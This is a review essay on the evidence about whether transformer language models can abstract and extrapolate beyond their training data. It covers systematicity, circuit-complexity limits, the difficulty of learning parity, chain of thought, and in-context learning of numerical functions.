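# Can transformers abstract and extrapolate as people do? The evidence on their limits of generalisation

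## What the dispute is about

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, and predicts what comes next. Today's leading language models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are transformers. They write fluent prose and working computer code, but researchers disagree about how they do it. Some think the models learn general rules that they can apply to cases unlike any in their training data, much as a person who understands long addition can add numbers of any length. Others think the models learn a huge number of patterns that work well only on cases similar to the training data. The question reached the general press in 2023 through a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, and it is now part of the argument over whether such models can lead to general intelligence.

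### How a transformer produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a positional encoding supplies information about where the token stands in the sequence. The lists then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention first adds information to each position from other positions, in amounts that depend on the content. For example, the position of "it" may receive most of its new information from the noun that "it" stands for. A small network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts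 the next pass.

The model thereby assigns a probability to any whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, namely the product

p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

in which each factor is one next-token prediction. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, so that these factors come out high for real text. Developers routinely train large models on trillions of tokens, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), a review of what neural networks imply for theories of the mind.

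A forward pass uses the same number of layers however hard the question is. A model can do more steps of computation by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24 with no working, the model has to begin its answer after a single pass. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, later passes can use those results. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (which strengthens whatever led to successful attempts), to write a long chain of thought before answering.

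### Two rules that fit the same examples

The training distribution is the range of inputs and tasks from which the training data come, together with their frequencies. Training pushes a model towards good predictions on that distribution and leaves open what it will do elsewhere. A toy problem from cognitive psychology makes the gap plain. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, but he used only even numbers. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the last digit was 0 in every example. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of a book that first came out in 2001, cut the problem down to four digits:

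| Input | Rule A: copy every digit | Rule B: copy the first three digits, then write 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 (test) | 1111 | 1110 |

The first four rows are the training examples. Both rules reproduce them without error and differ only on the test. Answering 1111 requires assuming that the last column obeys the same rule as the others, and no example tests this assumption because none has a 1 in that column. The people Marcus asked answered 1111. His network generally returned 1110, which he describes as mathematically justifiable but plainly different from what people do.

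The cause is back-propagation, the standard method for adjusting weights. It changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit where the connection starts and the error passed back from the unit where it ends. The last input unit was always 0 during training, so its outgoing connections never changed. The last output unit's target was always 0, so it learned to output 0. Its error did not depend on the other output units' targets, so learning to copy the first three columns did not teach the network to copy the fourth. In the ten-digit version, Marcus found that a network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers mastered the task, but one trained only on the even numbers failed to copy odd ones. It still failed when he varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and the number of layers.

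Whether the network generalises depends on how it receives the number. If it gets the whole number as one quantity and can only multiply it by a single weight, the examples 2 → 2 and 4 → 4 force the weight to 1, and 7 → 7 follows. Such a network copies any number, although it can learn very little else. The failure therefore comes from a particular combination of encoding and learning procedure, and Marcus himself rejects the claim that no network of this family can represent rules.

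None of these networks was a transformer, and the 1998 proof does not apply to transformers as it stands. This is because a transformer uses the same weights at every position in the sequence, so training on one digit's position can affect how the model handles another. Attention can also move content between positions, which Griffiths and colleagues liken to the memory addressing that is central to symbolic computing.

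The logical problem does carry over to language models. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of judging language models by their average error, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) consider a language in which every string is a run of a's followed by equally many b's. Every string therefore obeys two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The opening "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in training. Given that opening, one model might add two b's to make the counts equal, and another might add something else. If the two models agree on all legal strings, they have identical training and test errors, and no further data from the same source will tell them apart. Which model training produces depends on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data. The dispute about transformers is largely about whether their inductive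 biases resemble ours.

How firmly people prefer the general rule is less certain than the copying example suggests. Marcus calls his own testing of adults informal, but he has better evidence from infants. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to sequences with one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and then heard sequences of new syllables. They attended longer when the new sequences broke the pattern. But Marcus also cites a study in which people adapted to altered feedback while pointing with a computer mouse. Their adjustment faded quickly with distance from the locations where they had received the feedback, so in that task they behaved rather like the network.

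### What counts as outside the training data

An abstraction is a rule over roles or variables that applies to any items that fill them, such as "copy x, whatever x is". English speakers have one for verbs, so they can add "-ing" to a verb they have just invented. A table that lists the right output for every known input gives the same answers on those inputs without containing the rule. Extrapolation means giving correct answers on out-of-distribution cases, which the training distribution makes impossible or extremely rare. A learner that has the abstraction should extrapolate wherever the rule holds, but one that extrapolates in a single test may have only a narrower rule that covers the cases tested.

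When someone fits a curve to measurements for x between 0 and 10, an estimate at 5 is interpolation and an estimate at 20 is extrapolation. For data with many variables, the usual generalisation uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation and one outside as extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this definition stops being useful when there are many variables. They draw on a theorem about points scattered uniformly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull if the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if the number is smaller. As a rough guide, the threshold at d = 100 is about 11 trillion points, and even a small greyscale picture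 of a handwritten digit has several hundred dimensions.

The geometric reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives, is that in high dimensions nearly all the volume lies close to the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 1 per cent of the radius holds about 63 per cent of the volume.

The problem persists inside a trained network, even though the network compresses its inputs into something more orderly. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with an image-recognition network. When they used ten of its 512 internal dimensions, 90 per cent of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell within the hull of the training pictures. When they used thirty, only 1 per cent did. Image models do well on ImageNet test pictures, so falling outside the hull is no sign that a model will fail, nor is success there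 evidence that it has found a general rule.

The copying task shows that the convex hull is a poor fit for the present question. Binary strings of a given length are the corners of a cube, and no corner lies within the hull of the others. Any string missing from the training examples is therefore outside their hull, whether it is even, like 0110, or odd, like 1111. Yet networks of the kind Marcus tested can often copy a missing even number. His own definition separates the two cases. He counts an input as outside the "training space" if it contains a feature value that no training example had, as 1111 does with the 1 in its last place.

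A claim about extrapolation means little unless it specifies how the test differs from training, because success with one kind of difference is weak evidence about the others. The test may use longer inputs, as when a model trained to add numbers of up to ten digits has to add twenty-digit numbers. It may use values outside the training range, as when a model trained on a curve for inputs between −1 and 1 has to predict its height at 3. It may combine familiar parts in a new way, for instance by putting a known noun in a grammatical role it never had in training. Or the task itself may be new, so that the model has to work out a rule that none of its training problems used.

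The dispute is also about how far a test falls outside the training data. A researcher who trains a small network from scratch knows what its training data contained. When a model is trained on trillions of tokens of mixed text, it is hard to establish that nothing similar to the test occurred, and often the most anyone can claim is that such text is extremely rare. But a prompt need not be entirely new to cause trouble. Reizinger and colleagues prove, for one simplified model of text, that two predictors can agree almost perfectly overall and still give different answers to sufficiently rare prompts, because those prompts contribute almost nothing to the average error.

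### The older argument about systematic thought

The debate was already ten years old when the copying example appeared. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind through networks of simple units. Their premise was that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thing can also think related things. An English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from a phrase book could understand one and not the other, since they could learn any page without the rest.

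They explain this by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. If a mind stores the first thought as a structure with places for a lover and a loved one, it has everything it needs for the second. A network without such structure might represent the two thoughts by unrelated patterns of activity, and then it would be a coincidence that minds able to think one can always think the other.

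Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that the brain might be a network at a lower level, which runs a symbol system much as circuits run a program. So they did not argue that networks can never behave systematically, a point Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) restate in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. Their example is a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four produces perfect behaviour but doesn't explain why every speaker has all of them, whereas a rule that combines two terms with a relation does.

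Some connectionists answered by building the structure into their networks. Paul Smolensky represented a role and its filler as two lists of numbers, then multiplied every entry in one by every entry in the other to produce a grid that records the pairing. In an example from Marcus, John is 110 and the agent role is 011, so the rows of the grid are 011, 011 and 000. Others questioned the argument itself. David Chalmers objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if the argument worked, it would rule out systematicity in any network, including one that implements a symbol system, and therefore in human thought, since the brain is a network. Another objection is that a symbolic program can also be written to accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas concede this, but reply that such a program needs an extra restriction that a systematic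 one does not.

A more recent answer is that networks can acquire the structure from data. Griffiths and colleagues point out that language and computer code are products of symbolic systems, and argue that a network trained on them can learn to approximate those systems. They add that people are less systematic than the argument supposes, since their knowledge of the world sways their judgement of whether a conclusion follows logically. Goodale and Mascarenhas maintain that the challenge is still unmet. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. An engineer could accept a model that behaves systematically for no known reason, but a theorist of the mind could not. The engineer still has some reason to want an explanation, because without one, good behaviour on the cases tested gives little assurance about the rest.

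### Three claims that need different evidence

"Transformers cannot extrapolate" can mean any of three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

The claim that a network cannot generalise can be about expressivity, meaning what its architecture could compute in principle. On this reading, no setting of the weights would produce the right behaviour. Establishing that requires a mathematical proof, and a single working set of weights would refute it. The claim is false for the copying network, because one can connect each input digit directly to its own output digit. Marcus said explicitly that his argument was about learning, not representation.

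It can also mean that good settings exist but training does not find them. This is a question of learnability, and the most suitable evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control all the training data. The answer may change with the data, the encoding or the learning procedure, as it did when the copying network received its number as a single quantity, so failure in one set-up does not imply failure in others.

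The last version is about the deployed system, which consists of the model, its chain of thought, any tools it can use (such as a calculator or code interpreter), and the harness (the software that manages its memory, tools and attempts). A limit on what one forward pass can compute may not apply to the whole system, because the system can run thousands of passes and write down partial results. Conversely, if a system multiplies long numbers by calling a calculator, its correct answers are very weak evidence of what its network has learned about multiplication.

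Test results can mislead even when the claim being tested is clear. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish systematic behaviour from the internal representations that might support it. A model can pass a test by using a shortcut that the test's designers overlooked. It can also fail despite having the right representation, if another part of the network interferes with its output. Developmental psychologists know the second problem well. An infant who does not reach for a hidden toy may know that the toy is there but have lost interest. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers need to support behavioural tests by directly studying what happens inside the network.

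## What theory says transformers can compute and learn

Mathematical proofs show that there is a limit to what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. In principle, a chain of thought removes most of that limit. It is less well understood how much of what a transformer can compute it can also learn through training.

### What one forward pass can compute

Theorists assess what a forward pass can compute by comparing it with a circuit of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level work simultaneously, so depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A transformer resembles a shallow, very wide circuit, because each layer handles all positions at once and the number of layers is fixed.

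William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits in the class TC⁰ can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one pass. TC⁰ circuits have constant depth, whatever the input length, and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, they may contain threshold gates, which check whether a weighted sum exceeds some value. A single threshold gate can determine whether most of a thousand bits are 1s. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) explains the result intuitively: attention computes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the sums and divisions in constant depth.

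The proof assumes that the number of bits the transformer uses to store each number grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of bits is fixed and the model rounds after every operation, the upper bound drops to AC⁰, a smaller class that lacks threshold gates and cannot compute a majority vote. The proof must also limit the network's width, because otherwise one position could collect the entire input and the small network that follows attention could do all the computation. TC⁰ is an upper bound, and theorists suspect that transformers cannot compute everything in it.

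Tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements probably lies above the ceiling. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction reorders them, for instance by swapping the first and third. Someone who works through the list only has to remember the current order. To save time, a team could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and nobody knows a method that keeps it constant. The problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, no transformer of fixed depth can track the cups through lists of every length in a single pass.

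The bound does not give the length at which a particular model must fail. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) describes transformers that use the pairing trick for any task that only requires remembering one of a fixed number of states (here, the 120 possible orders). Their depth grows with the logarithm of the length of the longest input, so doubling the list requires only a few more layers. A deep model might therefore track quite a long list without writing down intermediate steps.

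### What a chain of thought adds

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. A model can find it step by step by writing down the parity so far after each bit. The value starts at 0, each 1 flips it and each 0 leaves it unchanged, so for 1011 the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1. In symbols, tᵢ = xᵢ ⊕ tᵢ₋₁, where xᵢ is the current bit, tᵢ is the parity after that bit, and ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Each step needs only the current bit and the previous parity.

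In the cups example, too, if the model writes the new order after every instruction, each pass has to do at most one rearrangement, and the number of sequential steps grows with the number of instructions. The TC⁰ bound still applies to each pass but no longer to the whole computation.

Since 2019, several papers have proved that a transformer that generates enough intermediate text can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm by reading and writing symbols on a tape. In the most direct constructions, the number of tokens the transformer generates is proportional to the number of steps the machine takes.

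Unlike the transformers in use, those in many of these proofs have hard attention, in which a position draws only on the highest-scoring positions, and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction needs neither, but its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the text's length. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for their construction up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas the same kind of rounding can break earlier constructions on short texts.

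They also study models that periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary alone. The text a model must keep in view then grows with the memory the task requires rather than with the time it takes. As a test, they trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size without summaries failed once the text passed a certain length. Making those models larger helped, as the new theory implies. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, which should help according to the older theory, made almost no difference.

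### Does bounded computation put a ceiling on agents?

Some people infer from the limits of a forward pass that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, must fail at anything complex. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) presents this as a theorem. The paper starts from the fact that attention compares every token with every other, so a prompt of N tokens takes roughly N²·d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model and found that it performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt.

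According to the theorem, a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N. The proof relies on a 1965 result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one. Sikka and Sikka add that agents cannot in general check each other's work either. Their example is confirming that a proposed route through 20 cities is the shortest, which by brute force means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others.

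But N²·d is only the computation needed to process the prompt, and the proof requires a limit on the total. A model does more computation with every token it writes, so the total has no limit unless the output length is restricted. In the paper's first example, a model must list every string of k symbols drawn from a set of two. The paper's objection is that this takes 2ᵏ steps, but the full answer contains 2ᵏ strings, so a model that wrote it out would run at least 2ᵏ passes. The model might well run out of room, but that would be a limit on output length, which does not appear in the theorem.

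Their second example, matrix multiplication, fails by their own way of counting steps. The textbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. But the matrices have 2n² entries between them, so the length N of a prompt that contains them is at least 2n² tokens. N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³.

Sikka and Sikka say they intuitively doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, for two reasons. The first is that each step is still subject to the same bound. But a task that is too much for one step can still break down into easy ones, as tracking the cups does, and the Turing machine results show that any computation breaks down in this way. The second is that developers allow far fewer tokens than many tasks would need. This is often true, but it depends on the budget and the task, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

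Tools weaken the argument further. An agent can write a few lines of code that multiply two matrices and let an interpreter perform the n³ operations. Sikka and Sikka point to composite systems as a way to reduce the problem, and accept that several models together can do more than one model can alone. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem about every agent built on a language model.

A model that has to answer at once, or within a fixed number of tokens, still cannot do tasks that need more computation than it gets. The same is true of any computer with a deadline. A machine that checked a billion routes per second would need years to check every route through the 20 cities.

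### Why parity is hard to learn

The results so far concern what transformers can compute, which is not always what they can learn. Parity is in TC⁰, and David Chiang and Peter Cholak built by hand a transformer that computes it in one pass, but they found that ordinary training could not in practice reach their solution. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, learn parity easily and generalise to longer strings.

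Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to how much the answer depends on single bits. For a function f that gives a yes-or-no answer for each string of n bits, the average sensitivity is

asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ s(x, f),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ strings x, and s(x, f) is the number of bits in x that would change the answer if flipped. With three bits, flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity is 3. For majority, the strings 000 and 111 have no such bit and the other six strings have two each, which gives an average of 1.5. The gap widens with length. At 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101 and majority about 8.

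Attention averages over positions, so flipping one of n bits typically shifts the result by only about 1/n. Parity changes with every flip, so a network computing it has to magnify that shift. It can do this through layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread. When the numbers are nearly equal, rescaling involves dividing by a very small number, which magnifies their differences. Longer strings require more magnification or larger weights, but magnification also increases the effect of small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes parity, even a tiny random change to its weights will, on average, spoil its predictions on sufficiently long strings.

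Training changes the weights in small steps, so it would probably struggle to find a solution whose close neighbours nearly all fail, and a near miss would probably break down on longer strings. This is an inference, since the proof describes the set of possible weights and not the path that training takes through it. The theorem also concerns the limit of very long inputs, and it covers transformers in which every position can attend to the whole string, while in language models each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

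Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit the theory. They trained transformers on strings of a single length, from 4 to 30 bits, and measured how much random changes to the weights altered the output. The effect increased steadily with length for parity, but for majority and two other insensitive functions it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely increased. Some runs did learn parity. In the 39 successful runs they report on at length 25, the error dropped suddenly, just as the solution became sensitive to changes in the weights.

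In another experiment they drew random yes-or-no functions of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had them label all 1,024. The networks' labels were less sensitive than the true functions, especially when the networks were trained on fewer examples. This kind of inductive bias determines whether a network learns rule A or rule B in the copying problem. Transformers tend to learn rules in which single bits matter little, and whether that helps depends on the data.

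Writing out the running values removes the difficulty, because each value depends on only two others and sensitivity no longer grows with length. Hahn and Rofin found that the solution remained robust at lengths of around 300. A chain of thought therefore helps with parity for a different reason than with the cups, since a single pass could compute parity but the way to do so is hard to learn through training.

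### Programs built from counts

C-RASP, a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced, describes transformers from below. A C-RASP program keeps true-or-false values and whole-number counts at every position. Information can move between positions in only one way, the prefix count

C(i) = #[j ≤ i : B(j)],

which is the number of positions up to i where the statement B is true. A program can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false values with "and" and "not". To decide a majority vote, it counts the 1s, counts the 0s and compares the totals at the last position. To check brackets of one type, it verifies that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point and that the totals match at the end. No C-RASP program computes parity.

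Each C-RASP program translates into a transformer whose attention gives equal weight to all earlier positions. C-RASP is therefore a lower bound on what transformers can compute, and TC⁰ is an upper bound. The lower bound understates transformers' abilities in one respect, because real attention can also search for an item by its content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that to look up one of 2ᵐ labelled items, a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about 2ᵐ/m, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width roughly proportional to m. For a million items (m = 20), ignoring constant factors, the program needs a size of at least about 50,000 and the attention head needs a width of about 20.

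Theorists use C-RASP mainly to predict which tasks models can generalise to longer inputs. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) apply it to chains of thought. They prove that if a C-RASP program can generate the whole chain for a yes-or-no question from a fixed vocabulary, then the question belongs to TC⁰. For harder problems, such as the cups if the usual conjecture holds, a transformer with suitable weights can produce the right chain, but an idealised learner trained on short chains will fail at some greater length. That learner is guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs if the vocabulary grows with the problem, for example through a distinct marker for each memory location. Practical learners may do better or worse than the idealised one, but the proofs that a chain of thought can simulate any computer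 do not show that training on short examples will produce a model that does so.

### Seven theories put to the test

These theories contradict one another. Parity, for example, should be easy according to TC⁰ but hard according to sensitivity or C-RASP. Altabaa and colleagues worked out what seven theories predict for 19 tasks and compared the predictions with three lines of experiment. The tasks include majority, parity, binary addition, bracket matching, looking up items by position and finding paths in networks.

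In the first set of experiments, they trained a four-layer transformer on up to 65,536 examples of one size, n, and tested it on new examples of the same size, for n up to 256. In the second, they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using 27 configurations (three model sizes, each with nine positional encodings). In both sets, they ran each setup from five random starts. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, with reasoning switched off, at sizes up to 128. They counted a task as easy if the best run or model still scored at least 90 per cent at the largest size. For most tasks, guessing would score zero on this scale.

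The table gives the number of correct predictions. The last row, which follows from their results, is the score for predicting that every task is hard.

| Theory | A task is easy if… | Same size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | its rule concerns the order of symbols, without counting in cycles | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | constant-depth circuits without threshold gates solve it | 12 | 8 | 8 |
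| TC⁰ | constant-depth circuits with threshold gates solve it | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | a program of prefix counts solves it | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | many machines with small memories solve it in a fixed number of rounds of messages | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | a fixed amount of information about the earlier part of the input is enough | 12 | 8 | 8 |
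| Sensitivity | average sensitivity grows more slowly than the input | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| None | never | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP has the best record among the theories that cover all the tasks. But on language models, predicting that every task is hard does better than any of the theories. It also does better in the other two columns than TC⁰ and MPC, which both predict that 17 of the 19 tasks are easy. In general, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy, as one would expect if transformers can express more than they learn in training.

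A theory may also predict correctly for the wrong reason. Four theories rightly classed parity as hard, three of them because their models of a transformer cannot express it. But the networks failed parity even on their training examples. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 examples, accuracy on a sample of the training data ranged from 49.7 to 59.1 per cent across the five runs, where guessing gives 50. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, so each appeared about 256 times, and a lookup table would have been enough. A lack of expressive power cannot explain this failure, and Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real cause. But the sensitivity theorem concerns very long inputs, so it doesn't strictly account for a failure at eight bits, and Hahn and Rofin's successes at 25 bits show that the outcome depends on the training set-up.

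Other failures also seem to be failures of learning. In binary addition at the larger sizes, accuracy varied widely between runs and improved with more data. In another task, networks had to decide whether a given link appeared in a list of links between nodes, and they failed when the only feedback was on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and gave feedback on every link. With these changes, the network solved the task at every size except 128, where its best run reached 87 per cent. One configuration trained on sizes up to 32 succeeded up to 256. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which mattered more, but the results show that a small transformer can do the task.

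The networks also learned tasks that some theories exclude. They learned majority and extended it to 256 bits, although it is hard under Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO because these assume hard attention. They also learned to find the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and report what followed it, which C-RASP programs cannot do (trained language models contain circuits for this, known as induction heads). Five of the 27 configurations extended this to 256 symbols. The evidence for some of the other successes is weak. For brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, only one random start in one configuration reached 256.

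With reasoning turned off, the language models succeeded reliably only at checking whether every bit is 1 and whether a link is in a list. As the inputs grew, they failed at checking whether most bits are 1 and at looking up an item by position. Small transformers trained for those two tasks learned both, so the failures must come from how developers train the language models or how the models split text into tokens, not from the architecture.

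Altabaa and colleagues also ran the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on the same prompts with medium reasoning. It now solved most tasks up to the largest size tested, including parity and deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a network. Every theory that covers the path task classes it as hard for a single pass. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and a task that asks whether the bits at three given positions are all 1. The bracket failures probably reflect the answer format, which required a list of every legal next symbol after each symbol in the string. On binary addition, between 3 and 25 per cent of responses ran out of tokens, depending on the format, but leaving those out would not have changed any grade.

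## Learning functions from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model will usually answer "dog". It may have inferred the task from the two examples, or recognised one that appeared many times in its training data. To distinguish these possibilities, some researchers have trained small transformers only on numerical functions, so the researchers know every kind of function in the training data.

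### Training a transformer to fit functions

Most of these studies follow a design that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* To make one training sequence, they drew a random function f from a family, such as all linear functions, and some random inputs. The sequence lists each input followed by its output: x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), and so on. The transformer had to predict each output from the pairs before it. If M(Pᵢ) is its prediction from a prompt with i complete pairs and one further input, xᵢ₊₁, training minimises

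L = E[ (1/(k+1)) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (M(Pᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊₁))² ],

which is the squared error averaged over all positions in the sequence and over random functions and inputs. Each sequence had its own function, so the model had to get the function from the pairs. The numbers went into the network directly, not as text.

In the main experiment, each input was a list of 20 numbers. The function multiplied each number by its own weight and added up the results. Twenty examples are enough to determine the 20 weights, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, makes no error after 20 examples. The transformer's average error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an average error of 1.

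Memorisation cannot explain this result, because answering with the best match among the 32 million sets of weights used in training would have given a larger error, about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues restricted training to 10,000 sets of weights, the transformer did nearly as well as before, although the best match would then have given an error of about 0.5. It had learned a method that works for linear functions far from any in its training data.

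The method's accuracy depended on what changed. When all the example inputs shared a pattern of plus and minus signs and the final input had a different one, the error after 40 examples was still only 0.004. Tripling the function's weights raised the error to 0.03, but tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58.

Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on functions computed by small neural networks with random weights. Given 100 examples in the prompt, it could then fit linear functions, which it had never trained on, with an error of 0.01. The result is less surprising given that these small networks can closely approximate a linear function.

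### Choosing between families and combining them

In 2023, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni of Google DeepMind tested what happens when the training data contain two families of functions. Their paper, *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, received press coverage that year. They trained the same architecture, with 9.5 million parameters (adjustable weights), on about a billion sequences. Each sequence came from one family with probability w and from the other with probability 1 − w.

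They first used two families of linear functions of 20 numbers. "Dense" functions used all 20 weights, while "sparse" functions had only two nonzero weights. The prompt gave 16 examples, which is too few to determine 20 weights but enough to find a sparse function if the search is limited to sparse functions. Models trained on one family did poorly on the other. A model trained on an even mixture did about as well on each family as the model trained on that family alone, so it could identify the family from the examples. The same was true for other prompt lengths and mixing proportions, and when one family consisted of small neural networks.

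On functions with between three and seven non-zero weights, the mixed model's predictions fell between those of the two specialised models, which suggested that it might be able to combine the families of functions it was trained on. To test this, Yadlowsky and colleagues switched to functions of a single number and trained a model on straight lines and on waves of the form b·cos(2πωx), where ω is the frequency. The model fitted both well. They then gave it weighted sums of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both parts mattered they were erratic and did not follow from the examples. The evidence for this is a set of plotted predictions for individual prompts, not an average error over many.

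An example made up for this report shows what such a task requires. Suppose a learner sees the values of f(x) = x/2 + cos(πx)/2 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Best straight line | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The best-fitting line through the four points predicts 1.5 at x = 4, where the true value is 2.5. No wave of the kind in the training data fits either, because those waves start at their greatest height and a wave through these points would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.5. Someone who notices that the values zigzag while gaining 1 every two steps will answer 2.5. But a cubic curve also passes through all four points, and it gives −5.5. As in Marcus's copying task, the answer depends on the learner's inductive bias.

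Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves with unusual frequencies. The frequencies in training averaged 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately rare frequencies, but its predictions broke down as the frequencies became extremely rare.

### What an ideal learner would do

It is tempting to blame the architecture for the failure on sums, but a perfect learner with the same training data would have failed too. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) describe the learner that would minimise the training loss if it had unlimited data and computing power. It is a Bayesian learner, which begins with a prior (the probability of each function in the training data) and updates those probabilities as it sees examples. With two families, its prediction is

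M(P) = β₁·M₁(P) + β₂·M₂(P).

Here M₁(P) is the best prediction for someone who knows that the function belongs to the first family, and β₁ is the probability, given the prompt, that it does. M₂(P) and β₂ are defined the same way for the second family.

If the families are lines and waves, a sum of the two has a prior probability of zero, and no number of examples can raise it above zero. If a learner treats the examples as exact, nothing in its prior fits them and the formula gives no answer. A learner that allows for some noise would choose the line or wave that comes closest to fitting. In the example above, that is a line, so its prediction would fall well short of 2.5, and the training loss did not reward the transformer for doing any better.

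This defence does not apply to the rare frequencies. They had a small but positive probability in training, so an ideal learner could identify such a wave from enough exact examples, since none of the more common waves would fit them all. The transformer did worse than an ideal learner on these frequencies. But a hundred sequences in a billion contribute almost nothing to the average loss, which is the problem Reizinger and colleagues identified with rare prompts.

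Panwar and colleagues found that transformers often come close to the ideal learner. In one experiment, they trained a transformer on two families of linear functions of ten numbers. The first weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other. The transformer's errors and the weights implied by its predictions matched those of the ideal learner almost exactly at every prompt length.

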